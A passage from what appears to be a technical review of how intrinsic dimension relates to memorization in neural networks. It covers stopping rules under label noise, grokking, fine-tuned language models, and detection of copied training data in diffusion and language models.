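More noise moves the best epoch earlier and the complexity peak later. At 60% and 80% noise, the peak came near the epoch when the network's average confidence in its predictions reached about 0.6. With so many wrong labels, confidence climbs that high only as the network memorizes them. At low noise, the peak and the best epoch are close together, although they have different causes.

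Test accuracy also peaked well before memorization was visible in the predictions, where the memorized fraction did not reach 10% until epochs 10 to 12. A signal that perfectly identified when memorization began by this measure would therefore come too late to stop these networks at their peak accuracy.

The rules ranked in the same order on FashionMNIST, with other optimizers, with a falling learning rate, and with weight decay. But all the networks had the same small architecture, and Baygorrea and Gomes reimplemented Label Wave from its published description. They also added Label Wave and noisy validation to the comparison after settling on their original protocol.

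### Testing the turning point in LID the same way

Testing LID at one noise rate is not enough, because a stopping rule can look good at some rates and not at others, as the complexity peak does. Ma and colleagues plotted their original LID curves at 40% noise, where the complexity peak also looks like a good rule. They tested D2L at other rates, but only by its final accuracy. A proper test would record LID at every epoch over a range of noise rates and measure the accuracy lost by stopping at its turning point, with Label Wave and noisy validation as the baselines to beat.

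Stopping rules should also be tested on clean data, where they may stop training for no good reason. With clean MNIST labels, there is no memorization to make the number of changed predictions rise, so when Label Wave stopped depended on its patience, $p$. The median stopping epoch was 12 with $p=3$ and 37 with $p=10$. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about half a point, because accuracy had almost levelled off. It would do more harm in a network that keeps improving for a hundred epochs. In one comparison on clean CIFAR-10 labels, D2L finished 2.6 points below ordinary training.

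Pair-flip noise tests whether a signal depends on wrong labels being scattered. Under this noise, the complexity peak came within the first two epochs. Ma and colleagues' explanation for the rise in LID also fits pair-flip noise less well. A stopping rule may also have less time to react. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 memorized pair-flip errors sooner than symmetric ones.

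Song and colleagues chose when to stop by using a small clean validation set or, if the noise rate was known, by stopping when the training error had fallen to that rate. The second rule would be another baseline that is easy to run, because there are simple ways to estimate the noise rate early in training.

Pair-flip noise also makes memorization harder to date. After one epoch at a 40% rate, the networks of Baygorrea and Gomes predicted the assigned wrong label for 21.0% of the corrupted pictures. But they had simply confused some neighbouring classes. They would have matched 19.4% of the wrong labels even if their predictions did not depend on which pictures were corrupted. Baygorrea and Gomes correct for this with

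$$\kappa = \frac{M - M_{\text{chance}}}{1 - M_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $M$ is the memorized fraction and $M_{\text{chance}}$ is its value by chance. Here $\kappa$ is only 2%. Without the correction, memorization seems to reach 10% at epoch 1.8, and with it at epoch 6.9. Anyone comparing LID with memorization under pair-flip noise would need the corrected figure.

Small delays in stopping matter most at high noise. Averaging Label Wave's count over three epochs instead of one moved the stopping point by about one epoch, and averaging over five moved it by about two. At 80% noise, the accuracy loss grew from 1.1 points without averaging to 3.0 with three epochs and 5.6 with five. D2L may not flag a rise in LID until a few epochs after it begins, so its rule could substantially reduce accuracy at this noise level even if the rise began at the right epoch.

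The settings also have to be fixed in advance. LID has many, including the layer, the images, the number of neighbours and the window length, and some combination will probably look good on any one set of runs. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked 16 rules using five random seeds and half of the test images, then scored the winner on five other seeds and the other half. The winner, Label Wave with $k=1$, lost 0.5 points on average over noise rates from 20% to 80%, compared with 22.2 for the complexity peak. However, their ranking used clean labels, which someone with only noisy data would not have.

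### Networks that get better after fitting the noise

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) challenge the assumption behind all of this, that there is an earlier, better epoch to find. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 2,800 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They added 1,400 pictures of automobiles, 20% of the training set, and labelled each one "cat" or "dog" at random. A network can fit these random labels only by memorizing them. They tracked the share of automobiles on which the network disagreed with the assigned label, and its test error on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs.

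The networks ranged from two-layer convolutional networks to deep residual ones, with roughly 1, 10 or 100 times as many weights as training pictures. Most curves average about 30 runs of 1,500 epochs. In the smaller and shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every automobile. Their test error rose very little afterwards, so stopping early would have had almost no benefit.

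The result also held with cross-entropy loss, randomly altered images and a decaying learning rate, in five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each. In further runs with a residual network, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová raised the share of automobiles to as much as 80%. Final accuracy varied a good deal between these conditions but stayed close to the best value reached during training.

Automobiles are an unusual kind of label noise, though. Every cat and dog is labeled correctly, so a network could keep the automobiles in a separate region without changing the boundary between cats and dogs. To check this, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová replaced the automobiles with extra cats and dogs that had random labels. The deeper networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some of those trained with the square loss later became noticeably less accurate. About half of the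 random labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of the training labels were wrong.

That is much less noise than in most of the experiments where early stopping helps. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 40% symmetric noise, and its test error still rose as it fitted the wrong labels. So large, deep networks can still benefit from early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image classifiers do not benefit from it even with extensive label noise. Their evidence supports this when the noise falls on a separate class or is fairly rare, but not when 40% of the pictures in the tested classes have wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues also write that when there is little noise, test error often keeps falling and early stopping may be unnecessary.

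### One ratio decides whether to stop

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analyse a simpler model in which they can prove when stopping helps. It is a *kernel* method, which scores a new input by comparing it with every training example:

$$f_t(x) = \sum_i a_i(t)\,k(x_i, x).$$

The fixed function $k$ measures how similar two inputs are. Training adjusts only the coefficients $a_i$, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Most labels follow a shared rule based on which side of a flat boundary the point lies on. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random.

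When the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, only the strengths of two parts of $k$ matter. The linear part, with strength $\mu_1$, spreads what the model learns from one example to other inputs, which is how it learns the shared rule. The rest, with strength $\mu_\star$, matters only when $k$ compares an example with itself. It lets the model fit the label of one example with hardly any effect on other inputs, so it is useful for memorizing. Whether early stopping helps depends on whether the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ is above the threshold

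$$c(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The threshold is 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.55 with 40%. It does not depend on the number of training examples.

If the ratio is above the threshold, the model relies too much on the linear part to fit the random labels, which distorts its predictions for new inputs. Test error falls and then rises, so stopping early helps. If the ratio is below the threshold, test error falls until the model has fitted every label exactly, but it ends higher than it would with a better kernel. If the ratio is at the threshold, test error also falls to the end, and it ends lower than any other kernel in the family reaches at any time.

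The memorizing part can improve predictions on new inputs because it weakens the model's response to directions in which the inputs vary little. In a direction where the training inputs have variance $s$, the fully trained model uses only a fraction $s/(s+b)$ of what it would learn without the memorizing part, where $b = (\mu_\star/\mu_1)^2$. If $b$ is 1, this fraction is 80% for a variance of 4 but 20% for a variance of 0.25. Low-variance directions contain the least information about the rule relative to noise, so some shrinkage is useful. Early stopping has a similar effect because the model learns these directions last, but stopping early helps only when $b$ is too small for the amount of noise.

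Even above the threshold, stopping early can help only a little. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, it helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report gains of only a few tenths of a point. They do not claim that deep networks learn a representation like the best kernel, and how a network could come to behave this way is still an open question.

### When a rise in dimension is no reason to stop

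If LID rose in one of the larger networks while it was fitting the automobiles, the rise would correctly mark memorization. But stopping then would not improve accuracy, and might reduce it if the network was still improving on cats and dogs. Knowing when a network is memorizing is therefore not enough to justify stopping.

Accuracy on noisy held-out labels is more useful than Label Wave or the turning point in LID for deciding whether to stop early, because it keeps rising if the network keeps improving. The other two do not measure accuracy, so neither can show whether the epoch it picks is better than the final one.

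A flat LID curve would not show whether stopping early would help, either. In the kernel model, the features stay fixed during training, so their estimated dimension would stay the same even as the model memorized every random label, whether or not its test error rose. Test accuracy could also fall without a rise in LID in real networks if noise has little effect on their hidden layers.

Neither Baygorrea and Gomes nor Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured the dimension of a representation, so how LID behaves in these networks is unknown. The automobile experiment would be a good test, because it includes networks that memorize the same labels with and without losing accuracy. Researchers could estimate LID at the penultimate layer in every epoch, separately for the automobiles and for the test cats and dogs. If LID on the test pictures follows memorization, it should rise in both kinds of network.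 If it rises only in the small, shallow networks, it follows the damage to predictions on new pictures instead, which would make it a poor detector of memorization but a better guide to when to stop training.

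## Dimension when generalization comes long after memorization

Some of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks kept improving on new pictures until they had fitted every training label. In *grokking*, a more extreme case, a network fits all its training examples, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then learns to get nearly all of them right.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found generalization long after memorization in small transformers that learned operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn from examples how the symbols relate. In one run, the network trained on half of all the possible division problems. It solved nearly all of these within 1,000 steps, but improved very little on the other half until about step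 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to solve nearly all of that half.

Every label in this task is correct. During the long delay before generalization, the network is still memorizing, because it fits the training examples but not new ones. Researchers can therefore use grokking to test whether dimension responds to memorization itself or only to conflicting labels.

### A rise during memorization and a fall at generalization

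Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 40,000 steps each, varying the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay. They applied TwoNN to the last layer's activations on held-out problems. The estimated dimension dropped suddenly when accuracy on those problems jumped, and the estimate for the training problems followed the same trend. The lowest dimension averaged 8.53 in the networks that generalized and 16.16 in those that did not.

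Weight decay could explain part of that gap. In the same paper, ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a lower last-layer dimension when weight decay or dropout was stronger. Strong weight decay also makes grokking happen sooner, so it could have separately lowered the dimension and caused generalization. The sudden drop within single runs is better evidence, because weight decay stayed constant during each run.

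In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) used a local version of TwoNN on a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 197. They took up to 3,000 vectors from the last layer, applied TwoNN to the 64 nearest neighbours of each, and averaged the results. They trained on seven fractions of the possible problems, from 10% to 50%, with five runs for each.

The average dimension on the training problems rose for the first few thousand steps, while training accuracy quickly became almost perfect. The dimension then fell in the networks that generalized. Networks trained on only 10% or 15% of the problems did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise.

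Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, found a similar curve on test problems. They used 2,000 vectors, again with 64 neighbours, and trained with three moduli, three training fractions and five seeds. For addition modulo 197, the dimension rose to roughly 20–25 while the transformers memorized, then fell to about 5 when they generalized.

So the estimated dimension can rise while a network memorizes, even if no labels conflict. But the early rise alone is weak evidence of memorization, because Doimo also saw dimension rise at the start of ordinary ImageNet training. The stronger evidence is that the dimension stayed high for as long as the networks failed on new problems.

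The true dimension cannot have changed in these experiments, because there are only 38,809 addition problems modulo 197 and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The estimates must reflect how the points are spaced. They may fall because a network that has learned the rule can place problems with the same answer close together, whereas memorization gives no reason to expect this for problems the network has not seen. This would resemble the tightening of classes in image classifiers, but none of these three studies tested this explanation.

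Using the early rise to decide when to stop training would also be a mistake. The rise correctly indicates memorization, but the network at that point is still close to chance on new problems. D2L would do less harm, because the network's predictions already match nearly all the training labels, so blending predictions with labels would change almost nothing.

### Overfitting in fine-tuned language models

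Ruppik and colleagues also studied fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of text trains further on a specific task. They fine-tuned BERT with four seeds to sort lines of dialogue into seven emotion classes. At the end of each of eight epochs, they sampled 60,000 vectors from its last layer and estimated the dimension with 128 neighbours.

The dimension fell from about 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the end of training. The curves for training, validation and test data all had this shape. Validation loss increased strongly after the first epoch, so the model was overfitting by that measure. Ruppik and colleagues had not corrupted any labels, but the dimension still fell and then rose, as it did in the 2018 experiment.

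Ruppik and colleagues measured performance with two versions of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and left the large "neutral" class out of both. The version that gives common emotions more weight declined on validation data from the end of the second epoch, but the version that weights all emotions equally kept improving until about the third. Stopping when dimension was lowest would therefore have given a model that was worse at recognizing rare emotions.

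In another task, dimension was a better guide than validation loss to when accuracy had stopped improving. Using six seeds, Ruppik and colleagues trained the TripPy-R model to track what a user wants during a conversation. Validation loss was lowest after about 7,500 batches, but accuracy kept improving long after that. The dimension kept falling until roughly 25,000 batches, when it levelled off at about the same time as accuracy.

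A fall in dimension during fine-tuning does not seem to come from memorizing particular texts. When Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on a set of dialogues, the dimension fell for both the training dialogues and unseen dialogues from the same collection, but barely changed for Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments.

### Loops shrink in one study and grow in another

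Sun and colleagues looked for a change in loop persistence during grokking. They trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 and 113, using three seeds for each combination, for a total of twelve runs. For each run, they compared average persistence on 300 test problems before and after the network generalized. "Before" meant test accuracy below 50% and "after" meant at least 90%, with training accuracy of at least 99% in both cases.

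Persistence fell in ten runs and rose in the other two, by 3.7 and 4.5. The average change over all twelve was −35.2. But Sun and colleagues did not put the point clouds on a common scale, so smaller activations could account for some or all of the fall. Averaging over each period also makes it impossible to tell whether persistence changed before accuracy did.

Tang and colleagues found the opposite in the vectors their transformers assign to the input numbers. After they centred and normalized these vectors, total persistence rose from about 20 to between 30 and 50 for addition modulo 197. One long-lived loop became dominant, as expected if the network had arranged the numbers in a circle. The dimension can fall even as loops grow, because a circle is one-dimensional.

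The two studies differ in scaling and layer, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. In Tang and colleagues' fully connected networks, total persistence in the third hidden layer fell for moduli 113 and 149 but rose for 197. A change in loop persistence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring dimension.

### Whether the drop comes first

Ruppik and colleagues report that the drop in dimension coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy. The drop is therefore useful for recognizing generalization without held-out data. They describe their result as predicting grokking, but the drop would have to begin before accuracy improves to forecast generalization.

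Other measures related to dimension change at different times. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, used the participation ratio,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while a 90/10 split gives 1.2. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses spectral entropy, which also falls when a few directions dominate. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix, the table of weights that gives each input symbol its vector. This describes weights, whereas the other measures mostly describe activations.

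| Study | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | TwoNN, last layer | Drops as accuracy jumps |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Local TwoNN, last layer | Drops as accuracy starts to rise |
| Tang and colleagues | Local TwoNN, second layer | Drops as accuracy rises |
| Tang and colleagues | Persistence | Changes about 1,000 steps after accuracy in transformers, at about the same time in fully connected networks |
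| Kazanskii | Participation ratio, deepest hidden layer | Halves about 264,000 steps before generalization |
| *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* | Spectral entropy | Drops about 1,020 steps before generalization |
| Truong | Effective rank of the embedding matrix | Settles at least 10,000 steps after generalization |

Kazanskii found that the participation ratio fell long before networks generalized, but the timing of the fall did not help predict when they would generalize. In fully connected networks learning addition modulo 97, the ratio halved at about step 19,100, and generalization came at about step 283,400. The delay between the two varied about as much between runs as the time of generalization, with standard deviations of 33,800 and 33,500 steps respectively.

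Whether the drop comes before generalization also depends on how each is defined. Kazanskii reports that the dimension stayed high for most of training and then collapsed near the transition, so the early halving seems to be a separate event. The network counted as generalizing only once test accuracy had exceeded 99.9% of training accuracy in ten consecutive checks, so a drop could count as early even if test accuracy was already improving.

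Both measures could also give false alarms by falling in networks that never generalize. One of Kazanskii's five ordinary runs never generalized, and the timing analysis leaves it out. If the participation ratio halved in that run too, that was a false alarm. The spectral entropy dropped first in all ten seeds, but all ten generalized, so we can't tell from them how often it would drop in a network that doesn't.

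Truong's results suggest that a single measurement can mislead. In fully connected networks, the effective rank at the moment of generalization was three to five times its final value. Two settings had almost the same rank at that moment, about 46 and 48. In the first, the network only partly generalized and its rank stayed near 42, while in the second the rank fell to about 12. The timing of the compression also depended on the architecture. In a transformer, 87% of the compression was complete by the time of generalization. Adding layer normalization, which rescales each vector of activations, reduced that share to 25%.

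### Forcing the dimension down

If a lower dimension helps a network generalize, deliberately lowering it should make grokking happen sooner. Kazanskii tested this by penalizing the variance outside a chosen number of leading directions in each hidden layer. In the fully connected networks, the average time to generalize fell from 362,100 steps to 6,900 (counting the run that failed as 500,000). In small transformers, it fell from 66,400 to 33,000.

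The same penalty made generalization less likely in wider transformers. All five runs at width 64 generalized without it, but only two did with it. At width 128, the number fell from five to one. Kazanskii had tuned the penalty for width 32 and kept a target of four dimensions throughout, which may have been too few for the larger networks.

The exact dimension the penalty targets does not seem to matter much. In the fully connected networks, targets of 16 and 64 directions both led to generalization after about 7,000 steps. Stronger weight decay, which does not target dimension directly, also reduced the average to 27,200 steps. The penalty may work partly by constraining the network in general.

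### Lower dimension and generalization

With noisy labels, dimension falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises as it memorizes the errors. In grokking the order is reversed, with dimension rising while the network memorizes and falling when it learns the rule. In both settings, lower estimated dimension within a single training run roughly corresponds to better performance on new examples.

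A low dimension does not always accompany good generalization. Brown and colleagues found that excessive regularization kept lowering the last-layer dimension of image classifiers while validation accuracy got worse, even though training accuracy stayed near perfect. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with backward correction had low LID but poor accuracy. The early halving of the participation ratio also came long before the networks met the criterion for generalization.

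It is also unclear whether the fall in dimension during grokking means that memorization has ended. With correct labels, a memorized answer is the same as one worked out from the rule. Power and colleagues separated the two by giving some training problems the answers to other problems. Their networks always reached 100% training accuracy, so they memorized the wrong answers, but up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalization. Tang and colleagues' transformers also generalized with up to 10% of the training labels shuffled, but for those runs they report persistence and not dimension.

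Measuring dimension in such networks, separately for correctly and incorrectly labeled problems, would connect the two settings. If dimension fell for both groups while the network still gave the wrong answers it had memorized, the fall would indicate that the network had learned the rule, not that memorization had ended.

Testing whether dimension predicts generalization would require many runs with identical settings, only some of which generalize before a fixed deadline. In Ruppik and colleagues' experiment, the two groups had different amounts of training data, which is enough to predict the outcome without measuring dimension. The networks with a flat curve may also have needed more time to generalize. On a related task, Power and colleagues found that when networks trained on about 25–30% of the data, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by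 40–50%.

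## Dimension and the reproduction of training data by generative models

A generative model can also memorize by reproducing its training data. A language model may continue a passage word for word, and an image model may output a near copy of a training picture. Neither case involves a wrong label. Studies that relate this kind of memorization to intrinsic dimension usually associate more of it with low dimension, whereas Ma and colleagues associated the memorization of wrong labels with a rise in dimension.

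Reproduction can be extensive. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) cites the example of commercial language models that reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening tokens (words or pieces of words). In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) repeated 64 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures between 2 and 800 times each. Their model then generated 50,000 pictures, of which 16,605 were copies of those 64.

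Researchers test a language model's recall by giving it the start of a training passage and comparing its continuation with the original. *Hubble* (2025), for example, uses the first 50 tokens as the prompt and checks the next 100. If the test requires an exact match, a continuation that differs by a single word fails.

### Which passages a language model can recite

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, asked whether a passage's dimension affects how likely a model is to recite it. The experiment used 1,000 150-token passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train the GPT-Neo language models.

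Arnold ran each passage through BERT, which gives every token a vector that depends on the words around it. Each passage becomes a cloud of roughly 150 points, and TwoNN estimates the dimension of that cloud. A paragraph from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town had a dimension of 9.07.

Arnold then gave the beginnings of the passages to four models, with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. The models always generated the most probable next token, and a passage counted as memorized only if the continuation matched exactly. Repetition makes recall much more likely, so Arnold analysed three ranges of repetition separately.

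| Occurrences in the training text | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Less recall at high dimension | Less recall at high dimension |
| 10 to 99 | Less recall at high dimension, but a weaker effect | Slightly more recall at high dimension |
| 100 to 999 | Almost no relation | Almost no relation |

Arnold suggests that small models may memorize complex passages because they cannot compress them. But the reversal is slight, and the curves average the passages within 25 bins. If the 1,000 passages were split evenly among the three ranges, each bin would contain only about 13.

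This experiment measures the dimension of BERT's representation of the text, so the result would be the same if GPT-Neo had never seen the passage. The dimension may help predict which passages a model will memorize, but it cannot show when the model memorizes them.

Low dimension may also be a proxy for a simpler property, such as near-duplication or predictability. Many websites have nearly identical privacy policies, for example, but Arnold counted only exact repetitions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a linear relation between memorization and the entropy of the text, with predictable text easier to memorize. Comparing passages that have the same entropy and number of near-duplicates but differ in dimension would show whether dimension itself helps predict memorization.

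*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a model with 20 million parameters trained on 65,536 passages, more than it had the capacity to store. The passages it memorized most were typically those with the rarest words, and many were in languages other than English. This model was far smaller than any of Arnold's, so the result could fit the reversal in small models, but the two studies measure memorization differently.

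### Why an exact copy has dimension zero

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) propose that an image model has memorized a picture when the distribution of pictures it can generate has too low a local dimension at that picture. The local dimension is the number of independent ways in which the model can vary the picture, for example by changing a cat's pose, colour or lighting.

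The extreme case is a model that always outputs one exact picture $x$. A ball of any radius $r$ around $x$ then contains all of the model's probability, so the pointwise dimension is

$$\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\ln 1}{\ln r}=0.$$

The result is the same if the model outputs $x$ once in a thousand samples. The ball's probability is at least 0.001, so its logarithm never drops below about −6.9, while $\ln r$ goes to minus infinity. The dimension is therefore zero at any picture that the model has a positive probability of reproducing exactly, however varied its other pictures are.

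Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension work badly on copies of an image. Exact copies are at distance zero from one another, which leaves the LID formula undefined. If the copies differ by a little random noise in every pixel, the estimate can be high, because the noise spreads in every direction.

Ross and colleagues instead estimate dimension from the model itself. Most of their experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Such a model learns the *score* $s(x)$, a vector that points in the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable most quickly. One of their estimators, FLIPD, calculates

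$$\mathrm{LID}(x)\approx D+\sigma^2\left(\nabla\cdot s(x)+\lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates in a picture and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. The divergence $\nabla\cdot s$ is negative where the scores point inwards from all around.

If the model always outputs $x_0$, the score is $(x_0-x)/\sigma^2$, which points from every noisy picture back to $x_0$. At $x_0$ the score is zero and its divergence is $-D/\sigma^2$, so the estimate is $D-D=0$. If the model could vary the picture freely in ten directions, the score would point back only along the other $D-10$, and the estimate would be 10. Variation much smaller than $\sigma$ adds little to the estimate, so a near copy can also have a dimension close to zero.

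### Overfitting or the data

A model's local dimension can be low for two reasons, which Ross and colleagues distinguish by comparing the model's local dimension with that of the data. In *overfitting-driven* memorization, the model's dimension is lower than the data's, so the model has failed to learn some of the variation in the data. In *data-driven* memorization, the two dimensions match, but the data's dimension is itself low. For example, the images that fit a prompt naming one famous artwork vary little, so even a perfect model would come close to copying the artwork.

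Memorization caused by duplicates is data-driven. Ross and colleagues prove that exact duplicates can occur in independent samples only where the data distribution has dimension zero. Removing the duplicates would stop a model from copying a duplicated picture, but more training data or a better model, which can reduce overfitting, would not. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) builds on this framework but does not treat data-driven memorization as undesirable or duplication as an intrinsic property of the data.

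Ross and colleagues illustrated both kinds with 100 training points drawn from a circle and its centre. One point lay alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The diffusion model produced near copies of it, and the estimated dimension at those copies was about zero, although the circle is one-dimensional. The model also reproduced the centre, where zero is the correct dimension.

They then generated 50,000 pictures from each of two models already trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model and StyleGAN2-ADA, which turns a random vector directly into a picture. They searched for the closest training pictures and labelled the likely copies by hand. In both models, memorized pictures generally had a lower estimated dimension than the others. The training pictures behind the exact copies also had a low dimension, which suggests data-driven memorization. The diffusion model also showed evidence of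 overfitting, because its partial copies, which repeat a layout or an object, had a lower dimension than non-copies even though the matching training pictures did not.

In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a much larger text-to-image model, 86 memorized training pictures had lower dimension estimates than 4,251 others. Ross and colleagues could not estimate the dimension of the data at this scale, so they could not tell which kind of memorization it was. The strongest signal was a simpler measure from earlier work, how much the caption changed the score, but dimension estimates can identify memorized pictures without their captions.

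### How good a detector dimension is

A plain picture can have a low dimension without being a copy, which is why Ross and colleagues found some overlap between the dimensions of memorized and non-memorized pictures. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, compared memorized and non-memorized CIFAR-10 pictures of similar visual complexity, measured by PNG compression. A new estimator gave a randomly chosen memorized picture a lower dimension than a randomly chosen non-memorized one 99.87% of the time, so simplicity cannot explain the whole difference.

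FLIPD's numerical values are less reliable than its ranking. Osada tested FLIPD on artificial data in 3,072 coordinates, with true dimensions of 10, 80 and 200. Its average error was 256 for data on flat surfaces and 1,241 for data on curved ones. The new estimator, which counts the directions with almost no inward pull instead of summing over all directions, was off by about 5 in both cases.

Simpler measurements can do as well as dimension. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) compared memorization detectors on generated faces. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a memorized picture as more suspicious than a non-memorized one. Rectified flow is a related generator that learns a velocity from noise to picture.

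| Detector | Diffusion model | Rectified flow |
|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.845 | 0.720 |
| Normal bundle, another dimension estimator | 0.902 | 0.760 |
| Length of the score vector | 0.860 | 0.783 |
| Jaziri and colleagues' own measure | 0.956 | 0.870 |

The length of the score vector beat FLIPD for both generators and took less than a third of the time to compute.

### The same picture can have a high and a low dimension

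These results do not contradict those for noisy labels, because the dimension belongs to a different object in each case. In the earlier outlier example, a point 30 units from a line of points had an LID of 28.8, which describes its position among the training data. If a generative model trains on the line and the outlier and reproduces the outlier exactly, the model's output distribution has dimension zero at that point. This second dimension describes what the model can generate there.

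Isolated pictures are also the ones that diffusion models tend to copy. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured each training picture's distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Pictures in sparse regions had more copies among the generated samples. A model can blend training pictures that lie close together into something new, but it has no nearby pictures to blend with an isolated one.

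| Setting | What the dimension describes | Relation to memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, Ma and colleagues | A classifier's representations of different pictures | Rises late in training, as test accuracy falls |
| Delayed generalization, Ruppik and colleagues | A network's representations of different problems | High during memorization, then falls |
| Text, Arnold | BERT's vectors for the tokens of one passage | Lower for passages that models recite, if repetitions are few |
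| Images, Ross and colleagues | The pictures a model can generate near a given one | Lower at copied pictures |

A monitor that flagged rising dimension as memorization would miss an image model that was starting to copy, and one that flagged falling dimension would give false alarms while a classifier learned its classes normally. The comparisons also differ, since Arnold and Ross and colleagues compared examples in finished models, not one model at different epochs.

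### Following generative models through training

In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) trained separate diffusion models on subsets of five image datasets. The estimated dimension declined smoothly as the number of images dropped from about 10,000 to 1,000, and approached zero with still fewer. They conclude that a model loses its degrees of freedom gradually before it copies exactly. Their results come close to a training curve, but they compare models trained on different amounts of data rather than successive epochs.

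In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) followed models as they trained on small greyscale pictures of faces. They measured how consistently the scores around a picture point inwards. Before the models generated any copies, the scores began to point inwards more consistently around training pictures than around unseen ones. Doubling the number of training pictures roughly doubled the time until the difference appeared.

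Their measure resembles the divergence in the FLIPD formula, but it uses only the directions of the scores, not their lengths, so it cannot be converted into a dimension. If the dimension around training pictures were falling, one would expect a stronger inward pull. Verma and colleagues also showed that these models had already stored pictures that they did not yet output. In one model, only 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but adding and removing noise 500 times raised the share above 30%.

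Jaziri and colleagues tracked the *effective rank* of a diffusion model's response to small changes in its input, which is roughly the number of directions in which its noise prediction changes. The rank rises as the dimension of the output falls. A model that always returns the same picture corrects a change in any direction, so the rank is $D$ and the output dimension is zero. If the output can vary in ten directions, the rank is $D-10$. At low noise, the effective rank was higher at later checkpoints, when the model copied more, which fits a falling output dimension. At intermediate noise, the response instead became concentrated in one direction, which lowers the rank. The trend therefore depends on the noise level at which the rank is measured.

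The signal may also be weak for some datasets. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) compared the same kind of response for memorized and new images across 38 training-set sizes. The two groups overlapped heavily on CIFAR-10 at every size but separated clearly on other datasets.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a curve for language models that looks more like the one for noisy labels. They measured the effective rank of the last token's representation across many texts, in two families of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The rank fell sharply at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. Their measure of memorization rose as the rank grew and peaked near the end of that growth.

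That measure, however, compares the model's probabilities with predictions based on how often short sequences of tokens occur in the training text, rather than testing word-for-word recall. About 72% of the matching contexts were at most four tokens long, so a model could score highly by learning common phrases without being able to reproduce any passage. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions also improved during the growth phase, so stopping when the rank began to rise would have produced a worse model.
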